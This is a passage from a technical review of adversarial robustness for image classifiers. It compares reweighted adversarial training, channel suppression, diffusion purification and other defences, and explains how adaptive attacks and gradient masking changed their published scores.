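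The step count is also a crude measure of distance. GAIRAT's algorithm assigns κ = 10 both to an image that is first misclassified at the tenth step and to one that is never misclassified, so both receive almost no weight. The count also depends on the attack. In one example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, ordinary PGD stalled after 14 steps and had not succeeded after 50, so the image looked safe, but PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size succeeded at the fifteenth step.

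### What GAIRAT's score concealed

GAIRAT looked like a large improvement at first. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10 and kept its best version. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 51.96% with plain adversarial training to 57.81%, and clean accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. When the attack used five random starts of 40 steps each, GAIRAT still led by 4.3 points.

GAIRAT's lead over plain adversarial training disappeared when Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) made a small change to the attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, they multiplied the logits by ten before computing the loss that PGD follows, which changes the direction of the attack but not the network's predictions. They retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone and compared the results with the published scores for networks taken from the end of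 training. Under 20-step PGD, the change lowered GAIRAT's accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89%. It made the attack weaker against plain adversarial training, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. GAIRAT is therefore the less robust of the two when each network faces the more damaging version of the attack (43.89% against 46.73%).

The formula for the loss gradient suggests why scaling helped. For cross-entropy, the gradient is

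Σ p_j · (∇z_j − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes j

so PGD pushes towards each wrong class in proportion to its probability p_j. Suppose that the right class has a logit of 1.0, the strongest rival has 0.8 and eight other classes have 0. The eight weak rivals together hold 78% of the wrong classes' probability, so most of the push goes towards classes that are unlikely to win. After multiplication by ten, the strongest rival holds 99.7% of it and the attack concentrates on the nearest boundary. Running the original attack for longer doesn't fix the direction, which may be why, as Hitaj and colleagues noted, 200 small steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's score.

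AutoAttack confirmed the weakness. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran several attacks on WideResNet-32-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Attack on logit gap | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.80% | 49.43% | 53.38% | 48.46% |
| GAIRAT | 86.30% | 58.74% | 45.57% | 40.30% |
| MAIL with plain adversarial training | 84.83% | 58.86% | 51.26% | 47.10% |
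| TRADES | 86.36% | 54.88% | 56.18% | 53.40% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 84.00% | 57.40% | 56.20% | 53.90% |

GAIRAT beat plain adversarial training by 9.3 points under PGD but trailed it by 8.2 points under AutoAttack. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had conceded that GAIRAT does not perform equally well against all attacks, and argued that no defence trained on one attack can be expected to do so. But plain adversarial training also used only PGD, and its score fell by one point between the second and last columns, while GAIRAT's fell by 18.

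An earlier GAIRAT network, trained with extra images, scored 59% under AutoAttack. That score doesn't show whether the reweighting helped, because extra data raises robust accuracy by itself.

Misleading gradients explain why PGD overestimated GAIRAT's robustness, but not why GAIRAT produced a less robust network than plain adversarial training did. Kanai and colleagues examined the logit gaps of training images after an attack. Many images had large gaps under plain adversarial training, but under GAIRAT, MAIL, MART and MMA the gaps clustered sharply around zero. These four methods had not enlarged the gaps of the fragile images and had reduced those of the safe ones.

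A simplified model from the same paper helps explain this. Suppose that training could move an image's logits directly. With K classes, a weight of w and a long training time t, cross-entropy then produces a gap of approximately

log( Kwt + constant )

Doubling an image's weight adds only about 0.7 to this gap. Cutting the weight to 0.0001, as GAIRAT does for the safe image in the worked batch, subtracts about 9.2, or leaves almost no gap if training ends before one develops. In a real network all images share the same weights, so the safe image may still benefit from what the network learns from the others. Even so, cutting the weight of safe images can make them fragile faster than extra weight strengthens images that are already fragile.

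### Fragile units and channels

A network's internal units can also differ in fragility. The simplest score compares a unit's output on clean and attacked copies of the same images:

s = average of | a(x) − a(x′) |

where a is the unit's output. This is essentially what researchers call neuron sensitivity. A defender can add the scores to the training loss, an approach known as vulnerability suppression, or remove the units with the highest scores.

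The score measures how much a unit changes, but not how much that change lowers the logit gap. A unit that shifts by 2 but has a weight of 0.1 on the gap can lower it by at most 0.2, while a unit that shifts by 0.5 with a weight of 1 can lower it by 0.5. Training can also reduce the scores without making the network more robust, by shrinking a ReLU layer's outputs and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate.

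Channel suppression reduces the influence of whole channels, which are sets of units that apply the same filter at different positions in the image. Two methods from 2021, CAS and CIFS, predict which channels are carrying an attack on each input and suppress them. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, tested both methods on three data sets with two architectures and three kinds of adversarial training. In all 18 combinations, both methods were less accurate than the unmodified network under AutoAttack. With plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFS raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.12% to 51.30% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 43.65%.

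Their own method, called A3, weakens channels without switching them off. A small learned layer divides the channels into two groups. The method adds up the sizes of all the activations (s₁) and of those in the selected group (s₂), and computes

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

A3 multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If the selected channels hold 100 of a total of 1,000, f is 0.67, so the selected channels keep 33% of their strength and the others keep 67%. During training, A3 also produces an amplified copy by multiplying the selected channels by 1 + f and the others by 2 − f. One extra loss makes the weakened copy classify attacked images better than the amplified copy classifies its input. Another makes the weakened copy's logits similar for clean and attacked images. At test time, the network uses only the weakened copy.

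A3 improved AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 in every combination:

| Training | ResNet-18, before and after | WideResNet-34-10, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 44.28%, 47.28% | 48.18%, 51.62% |
| TRADES | 46.98%, 49.27% | 49.33%, 51.41% |
| MART | 45.88%, 47.29% | 48.51%, 50.59% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than one point in all six, and the module needs under half a million extra parameters.

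Most of the gain comes from the extra training losses. When Gonçalves and colleagues switched off the module in the trained ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was still 46.72%, so the losses account for 2.4 of the 3.0 points and weakening the channels adds about 0.6. Under 20-step PGD, the weakening adds 7.1 points. Because it helps so much more against PGD than against AutoAttack, it may be partly masking gradients, and an attack designed for the module could lower accuracy further. The baseline is also low. Kanai and colleagues reached 48.0% with plain adversarial training of a similar network, more than A3 achieved in this setting.

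Setting the selected fragile channels to zero gave 46.55% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly less than with the module switched off. One explanation is that these channels also carry information the network needs.

### Sensitivity that the network needs

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) makes a similar argument about the final layer. An ordinary final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the network's last features. A distance-based classifier instead chooses the class whose centre is closest to the features. Wang argues that weighted sums are more sensitive to small feature changes, which makes them easier to attack but better at separating similar classes.

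There is fairly direct evidence that insensitivity can reduce accuracy. When Wang replaced the final layer of a robust network with a simple distance rule on ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 78.5% to 76.5% and accuracy under attack fell from 58.3% to 55.1%. With 1,000 classes to separate, the loss of precision outweighed any gain in stability.

The explanation is less convincing. If z holds the features and w the centre of a class, then

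‖z − w‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 z · w + ‖w‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest centre is the one with the highest value of 2 z · w − ‖w‖². An ordinary final layer with a constant added for each class can compute this value, so for fixed centres the two classifiers can have the same boundaries. Any difference in robustness must come from the weights that training finds, or from how easily an attack can follow the gradients.

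Wang's full method groups the other images in a batch by the ordinary final layer's predictions, computes class centres from these groups, and mixes them with fixed class centres. It raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 58.3% to 60.6%. On the strongest CIFAR-10 network tested, it raised accuracy under attack from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

Wang acknowledges that the grouping step masks gradients, and therefore creates perturbed images by attacking the ordinary final layer and a smoothed copy of the method, then tests them on the real system. Wang also runs an attack that needs no gradients. This is much better than running PGD on the real system alone, but the transferred perturbations may miss weaknesses that only the complete system has. The reported gains are small enough that a better attack could erase them.

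### Fragile classes

Average robust accuracy can hide classes on which a network does very poorly. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported that an adversarially trained ResNet-18, tested on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, was 67% accurate on automobiles but only 17% accurate on cats. The gap was much smaller on clean images, where accuracy was 93% on automobiles and 65% on cats.

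Class-wise methods give weak classes more weight in the loss or a different perturbation budget. They can make the worst class much more robust while barely changing the average. CIFAR-10 has ten equally large classes, so raising robust accuracy on cats by 9 points adds 0.9 points to the average, and losing one point on each of the other nine classes cancels the gain. That trade helps a defender who cares about the worst class, but it doesn't increase overall robustness. Papers on these methods therefore need to report both robust and clean accuracy, for the average and for the worst class. Cats and dogs also look alike, so some of the difference in difficulty between classes comes from the images, and no choice of weights will remove it.

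Another reason to concentrate on particular classes is that some errors matter more than others. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Using Semantic Information*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out that mistaking one family of malware for another is less harmful than calling malware benign. Their method, region adversarial training, strengthens the boundary around one chosen class. It uses a small set of training images to find a single perturbation that pushes most inputs into that class, then retrains the network on images with this perturbation added.

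The defence reportedly improves accuracy against FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but its threat model assumes that the attacker does not know the network's architecture or weights. A single perturbation shared across images also reveals only one way to push them into the class, whereas a white-box attacker can look for a different way for each image.

### When reinforcement holds up

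Extra effort on fragile images can improve robustness under AutoAttack if the other images keep their full share of the training. Kanai and colleagues tested this with a loss called SOVR. It keeps ordinary cross-entropy for the safer images in each batch. For the images with the smallest logit gaps after the attack, it switches to

log(1 + exp(−z_y)) + Σ log(1 + exp(z_j)), summed over the wrong classes j

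This loss pushes the right logit up and each wrong logit down separately. In the simplified model, it eventually makes the logit gap twice as large as cross-entropy does, regardless of how either loss is weighted. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the measured ratio was 1.87. Larger gaps alone are weak evidence of robustness, but Kanai and colleagues also compared the gaps with the gradients and found that SOVR left fewer images within the estimated reach of an attack.

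Their AutoAttack scores at 8/255 include SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.0% | 51.9% | 45.6% | 23.7% |
| MMA | 37.2% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 18.4% |
| GAIRAT | 37.7% | 41.8% | 37.6% | 19.8% |
| MAIL | 39.6% | 43.3% | 41.2% | 16.7% |
| MART | 46.9% | 50.4% | 46.9% | 23.9% |
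| SOVR | 49.4% | 53.1% | 48.5% | 24.3% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 23.2% |
| TRADES with SOVR | 49.8% | 53.3% | 49.9% | 24.6% |

GAIRAT and MAIL, which take most of the weight away from safe images, lose robustness on every data set. MART weights the main loss equally for all images and stays within 1.5 points of plain adversarial training. Whether MART beats plain adversarial training depends on the baseline. It did so by about three points in the tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, but their ResNet-18 baseline reached only 44.9%, compared with 48.0% here.

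The gentler form of MAIL fits the same pattern. When Wang, Liu and colleagues added it to TRADES, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.1% to 50.6% for a ResNet-18, but only from 53.4% to 53.9% for the larger WideResNet. Clean accuracy fell by more than two points in both cases, so part of the improvement may come from trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy.

SOVR outperforms plain adversarial training by 0.6 to 2.9 points and changes clean accuracy by less than one point. Switching to TRADES, which treats all images equally, gives a similar improvement except on CIFAR-100. Combining SOVR with TRADES works best, but adds at most 1.4 points over TRADES alone.

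Kanai and colleagues got the highest accuracy under AutoAttack when they applied the new loss only to the most fragile images, the 40% with the smallest logit gaps. Applying it to every image widened the gaps on the training set further, but it increased the difference between training and test robustness. SOVR also helped when the training set was much larger. With a million generated images, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 59.3% under AutoAttack with plain adversarial training and 60.9% with SOVR.

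## Cleaning or randomising the input at test time

Adversarial training and its reweighted versions change the classifier's weights. A defender can instead leave a trained classifier mostly unchanged and stabilise its predictions at test time. Purification alters the input before classification to remove any adversarial perturbation. Other methods add random noise inside the network and average the results, or combine predictions from several versions of the image. Randomized smoothing also works at test time, but it comes with a proof of robustness, whereas the evidence for the defences below is their measured accuracy under attack. Stronger attacks have sharply reduced most of the published figures.

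### Projecting images back towards natural data

Natural images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. Early purification methods assumed that a perturbation pushes an image out of this region and that a second network could bring it back. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) trains autoencoders on unmodified images so that they reconstruct such images well and others badly. It rejects an input if the distance between the input and its reconstruction exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the classifier receives the reconstruction instead of the original.

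Meng and Chen found that the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the system every time if the attacker knew the autoencoder. They therefore assumed an attacker who knows the classifier but not the autoencoders. They trained several autoencoders and picked one at random at run time, which raised accuracy under the attack from 0% to 80%.

Carlini and Wagner broke this version without knowing the defender's parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders and searched for a small perturbation that passed all their detectors and fooled the classifier whichever autoencoder processed the image. Their detectors rejected 1% of clean images, ten times the defender's rate, so a perturbation that passed them would probably pass the defender's detectors too.

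In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner attacked APE-GAN, which cleans images with a generative adversarial network. This kind of network pairs a generator that produces images with a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. APE-GAN's generator learns to turn FGSM-perturbed images into clean-looking ones. Carlini and Wagner ran their usual attack on the generator and classifier together.

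| Defence and data set | Attack success | Mean ℓ2 distortion, undefended | Mean ℓ2 distortion, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet, MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN, MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Even with the largest relative increase, for APE-GAN on CIFAR-10, the perturbation would change each colour value by only about 3/255 if spread evenly.

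APE-GAN's generator also enlarged the perturbations it was supposed to remove. Its reconstructions were a mean distance of 5.8 from the original images, compared with 4.3 for the attacked images. Both distances exceed the distortions in the table, and Carlini and Wagner do not explain why, so only the comparison between them is informative.

The first-order formula shows how this can happen. If J is the matrix of the purifier's slopes and g is the gradient gap of the classifier, the estimated distance to a wrong answer becomes

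(logit gap) / ‖Jᵀg‖₁

A purifier therefore helps only if it shrinks changes in the directions the classifier is sensitive to. Training it on natural images or FGSM perturbations does not control its slope in every such direction.

### Noise inside the network

Random Self-Ensemble, which Liu, Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds Gaussian noise before each convolution during training and prediction. For each prediction, it runs the image through the network several times with fresh noise and averages the predicted probabilities. Each run behaves like a slightly different network, so the defender gets an ensemble while storing only one set of weights.

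Parametric Noise Injection (He, Rakin and Fan, 2019) learns how much noise to use. In its main form, it replaces each weight w with

w + α · η, where η ~ N(0, s²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, and α is a scale that the network learns for each layer. Noise makes clean images harder to classify, so ordinary training would tend to shrink α towards zero. He and colleagues trained on PGD perturbations as well as clean images, so part of the resulting robustness comes from adversarial training.

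The noise steadies the averaged prediction and also hinders the attacker, who computes a gradient for one random draw while the defender answers with another. Suppose the noise adds a normally distributed error to each component of the gradient, with a standard deviation four times the component's true size. An attack that uses only the signs of the components then gets about 60% of them right from one draw, 87% from an average of 20 draws and 99% from an average of 100. The robustness measured in an evaluation with too few draws therefore disappears when the attacker averages more of them.

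### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the autoencoder with a diffusion model. Their method, DiffPure, first mixes the image with Gaussian noise:

x(t*) = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ξ, where ξ ~ N(0, I)

The diffusion time t* determines a, and a later time adds more noise. The model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure used t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this gives noise with a standard deviation of about 43/255 per colour value, more than five times the common attack budget. The procedure resembles the denoised smoothing described earlier, but DiffPure classifies a single purified copy and gives no certificate.

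They proved that adding noise brings the distribution of perturbed images closer to that of clean ones. This supports the method in general but does not guarantee that any particular image returns to its original class. They also bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean one, but on CIFAR-10 the noise term alone adds more than 13 to the bound. That is over seven times the ℓ2 length of the largest perturbation within the common budget, so the bound cannot show that purification removes the perturbation.

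More noise hides the perturbation better but also removes detail that the classifier needs. *ADBM*, a 2024 paper on diffusion purification, reports that as the number of noising steps rose from 100 to 150, robust accuracy rose from 42.16% to 49.02% and clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.89%.

In DiffPure's first results, Nie and colleagues reported 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, using a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The AutoAttack result was about five points above that of the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra data. Perturbations built on the undefended classifier had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 89.58%.

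Attacking the whole system was difficult because purification at t* = 0.1 takes about 100 passes through the diffusion model, and ordinary backpropagation must store the intermediate results of all of them. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation. The method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate in practice.

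In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) approximated the purifier with fewer, larger steps and backpropagated directly through those. Later evaluators used checkpointing, which stores only the image at each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found that this roughly doubled the running time but kept memory use constant. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in earlier checkpointing code, including rounding differences that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass.

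These are the resulting scores for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Evaluation | Gradients | Rule for a correct answer | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purified copy | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | One purified copy | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full process | One purified copy | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full process | Majority of ten copies | 39.45% |
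| Kassis and colleagues | Full process | All ten copies, at every attack step | 17.19% |
| Du and colleagues | Full process | Average over 50 copies | 42.75% |

The scores for a majority or an average are close, although the classifiers and test images differ. Kassis and colleagues used 256 images, so sampling error alone is about three points. DiffPure therefore seems to keep about 40% accuracy at this budget, similar to the 44.0% that the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps under AutoAttack.

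The 17.19% figure measures a different risk. If each purification has a 10% chance of failing, an attacker who can submit the same image ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, although a majority vote would almost always be right. Wang, Fu and colleagues had already argued in *DiffHammer* (2024) that testing a single copy understates this risk. The stricter rule suits a service that allows repeated attempts, whereas a majority vote better describes how stable the average prediction is.

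Random draws can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *DiffAttack* (2023), an attack designed for diffusion purification, reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88% in its published results. When Du and colleagues reran it and tested each final image on 50 fresh purifications, accuracy was 61.57%. They warn that if evaluators count an attack as successful the first time purification fails, they can mistake an unlucky draw for a reliable perturbation.

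Randomness had inflated the original score, and an experiment by Nie and colleagues suggests by how much. When they removed the random noise from the denoising steps, accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, which they took as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. But the fully random version scores 42.75% when attacked with full gradients, so most of its apparent advantage came from the weak attack. The less random version might also score lower under full gradients.

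The claim for ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5 did hold up. Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% robust accuracy, and Du and colleagues still measured 77.65% with full gradients and 50 copies. The 0.5 budget is less than a third of the ℓ2 length that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

Other purifiers lost even more accuracy when retested. One uses an energy model to clean an image through 1,500 small random steps. Its published accuracy was 54.90%, but Du and colleagues cut this to 6.08% by attacking a version with smoother activation functions. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its published robust accuracy was 92.67%, but the software used in the original test ignored the gradient through the guidance, which was the only path from the input to the answer. With that gradient restored, Kassis and colleagues measured robust accuracy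 of 25.78% under a majority vote and 2.73% when all 128 copies had to be right.

Purification is attractive mainly because it does not assume a particular kind of attack. Kassis and colleagues tested this with smooth changes that spread across neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. DiffPure was at most 3.13% accurate, even with a majority vote over 128 copies on CIFAR-10. This undermines the broader claim that purification protects against unforeseen attacks, though it does not refute a claim about an ℓ∞ budget.

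### The cost of purifying and of testing

Nie and colleagues took 0.055 seconds to classify one CIFAR-10 image without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it, about 190 times as long. On ImageNet, the time rose from 0.062 to 17.14 seconds at the setting they used there. Voting over several copies multiplies the computation again. DiffPure took more than two thirds as long to make one CIFAR-10 prediction, without a guarantee, as Cohen and colleagues took to certify an image on hardware of similar age.

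The attacker has to repeat this computation at every step and for every random draw. According to Du and colleagues, a 100-step attack can take several days. *Keep It Real*, a 2025 study of purification based on image compression, reports a limited test of a diffusion purifier. The first attack took its gradients from a simpler substitute network and left 69% accuracy. Computing gradients through the entire defence lowered average accuracy to 28.1% but took two days on two A100 processors.

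Testing these defences takes a lot of computation, which encourages evaluators to use approximate gradients, few random draws and small test sets. The first two tend to overstate robustness. Defenders can make testing easier. For example, *NADD* (2026) uses a diffusion process of only 38 steps, partly so that evaluators can compute full gradients, although its robust accuracy was still measured on just 512 images.

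### Combining resolutions and layers

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that needs only one pass through the network. It makes copies of a CIFAR image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges them to the original size and stacks them into one input. Each copy also receives random noise, small shifts and changes in contrast and colour. The classifier needs some retraining to handle this input, but it doesn't need to be trained on adversarial perturbations.

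The defence also attaches a small classifier to several internal layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had observed that when an attack makes the final layer mistake a dog for a car, earlier layers still mostly indicate a dog. An ordinary average would let one badly fooled layer outweigh the others, so they combined the layers with a rule called CrossMax:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits.
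2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining value across the layers.
3. For each class, take the median or another middle-ranking value, and predict the class with the highest result.

Suppose that three layers give these logits, and that an attack has fooled the third:

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 3 | 7.7 |
| CrossMax with the median | 0 | −2 |

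The average gives "dog", while CrossMax gives "cat".

CrossMax also makes the gradient hard to use. The score for a class depends directly on only one layer's ranked value at a time, and a small step can change which layer that is. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this effect. They reported accuracy under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Attacks on the network also produced recognisable features of the target class, which they took as a sign of robustness.

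Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images from each data set. They built perturbations against a copy that averaged the layers instead of using CrossMax, then tested them on the real defence. Each row below adds to the attack in the row before, starting from PGD:

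| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations from the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Using whichever of this attack and a second one worked better on each image lowered the scores to 10.9% and 13.6%. Replacing CrossMax caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10, so CrossMax had protected the network mainly by misleading the attack. Recognisable perturbations were not a reliable sign of robustness either. The 72% figure came from a larger model that was not public, so nobody has repeated the attack on that network.

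The first version of the attack measured the perturbation budget at each stage from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, which allowed perturbations ten times too large. Fort found the error, and in the corrected version Zhang and colleagues saved the final images and tested them with a separate program.

### A 2026 claim of robustness without adversarial training

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. Both figures are higher than the best RobustBench scores, but they were measured with a different version of AutoAttack. Training took about 1/358 as much computation as it did for a leading adversarially trained network.

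The method, oscillatory predictive learning, replaces ordinary units with oscillators. Each oscillator is a vector u of length 1, and the network updates it by

u ← normalise( u + γ( Ωu + Proj( y + Σ Ju′ ) ) )

Here Ω rotates the oscillator, y carries information from the image, and J holds learned weights for the neighbouring oscillators u′. Proj keeps only the part of the influence that turns the vector instead of stretching it, and γ is the step size. The standard version uses two-dimensional oscillators, which move around a circle. Three blocks each apply the update three times, and the first block starts from random positions. Neighbours are meant to pull a disturbed oscillator back into alignment.

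The network first trains for 400 passes through the data to predict its internal representation of one altered view of an image from another view. It then trains on labelled images for another 400 passes. The preliminary training raised robust accuracy from 64.98% to 76.63%, but it did not raise the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, which stayed at 0.17%.

Habibi and colleagues mainly used the version of AutoAttack for random defences, which runs two gradient-based attacks, and they averaged gradients over 20 draws. They also tried PGD with up to 100 steps (76.10%) and Square Attack, which needs no gradients (81.81%). They took the higher score under Square Attack as a sign that the gradients were useful.

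In the transfer test, however, perturbations built on an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the AutoAttack score. A white-box attacker can also use transferred perturbations, so the true robust accuracy is at most 70.59%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may reduce it further.

This network's true accuracy under the strongest white-box attack could be much lower than 76%. Transferred perturbations lowered its accuracy by 16 points. They lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only 1.3 points, even though a direct attack nearly halved that network's accuracy. The surrogate networks differed, but a network that kept 76% under the strongest white-box attack should not lose so much accuracy to a transferred one.

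The comparison with earlier defences is also too favourable. Habibi and colleagues report a higher score than DiffPure's 71.29% under the same protocol, but full-gradient attacks have since reduced DiffPure's score to about 40%.

Some evidence suggests that the effect is real. The oscillator networks were more accurate in Gaussian noise than the ResNet-50, whereas the gradient-masking defences that Ford and colleagues tested did not improve accuracy in noise. Randomness does not seem to explain the score either, since a version without it reached 76.81%. But robustness depended heavily on the settings. Four-dimensional oscillators raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Two runs with identical listed settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%, which suggests that training is unstable or that the table omits a setting.

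The version without randomness would be the easiest to test further, because evaluators could run the full AutoAttack on it, including the targeted attacks, without averaging over random draws. The four-dimensional network would be a useful surrogate, because its architecture is almost the same and gradient attacks already work on it. Evaluators could also raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero, and count an image as safe only if every attack on it fails.

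## Attacking a defence with knowledge of how it works

Most published scores for purification fell once evaluators attacked the whole system, using gradients from every part of it. This is an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs for a particular defence after its details are fixed, using any method the threat model allows. Defences must be tested against adaptive attacks because a claim of robustness covers every permitted attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Stopping a standard attack is much easier, since almost any unusual component can disrupt an attack written for ordinary networks without removing any adversarial perturbations. Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations built on public models also mislead closed commercial systems, so secrecy offers limited protection.

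By 2020, nearly all newly published defences came with some adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. These figures come from Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, who nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they examined. They concluded that no fixed recipe works for every defence, but their case studies and earlier ones suggest an order of work:

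1. Write down what the defence relies on, using the code as well as the paper.
2. Check that the gradients carry information, and repair them if they don't.
3. Choose a loss that includes every component the attacker has to get past.
4. Run the attack until more steps stop helping, from several starting points.
5. Repeat the test with an attack that searches in a different way.
6. Try attacks that need no gradients, and perturbations transferred from a similar network.

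An attack tailored to a defence need not be complicated. An existing attack broke the 2017 noise defence, and GAIRAT's advantage disappeared when evaluators multiplied its logits by ten. Tramèr and colleagues keep their attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent because it is easier to find out why a simple attack has failed.

The first step can make the attack much simpler. One of the thirteen defences, a generative classifier from 2019, combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector. In the original tests, standard attacks could not reduce its accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10, even with perturbations of 25/255. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms varied much between classes. Running PGD on that term alone, with 100 random samples instead of ten, cut the classifier's accuracy below 5% at 8/255. They also noticed that the MNIST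 version sometimes misclassified unmodified images because of its randomness, so an attacker could succeed just by submitting the same image repeatedly.

### Defensive distillation and the missing gradient

The best-known example of gradient masking is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed as a way to smooth a network. It adds a temperature T to the softmax function:

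probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The defender trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for the training images. A second network with the same architecture then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. For deployment, the defender sets the temperature back to 1, which makes the predictions more confident, as *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) explains.

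Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation made the gradients an attacker uses about 10³⁰ times smaller. The success rate of their attack, which changes a small number of pixels, fell below 0.5% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

The small gradients come from the change in temperature. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times as large. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. At T = 1, the softmax uses these large logits without shrinking them.

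The two-class example from earlier shows the effect. Its loss gradient is the gradient gap times the wrong class's probability.

| | Ordinary network | Logits 100 times as large | Large logits divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 4 | 400 | 4 |
| Gradient gap | 200 | 20,000 | 200 |
| Wrong class's probability | 0.018 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴, stored as 0 | 0.018 |
| Size of loss gradient | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
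| Estimated distance to a wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The usual 32-bit number format can't represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the probability and the loss gradient are rounded to zero. FGSM and PGD follow the sign of this gradient, which is also zero, so neither attack moves the image, even though a perturbation of about 0.02 would still reach a wrong answer. Even multiplying the logits by only 19, which widens the gap between them to 76, would shrink the loss gradient by a factor of about 10³⁰.

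An attack on the logits avoids the problem. The slope of the logit gap is not multiplied by a tiny probability, so it is 20,000 and points in the same direction as in the ordinary network. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax also restores the signal.

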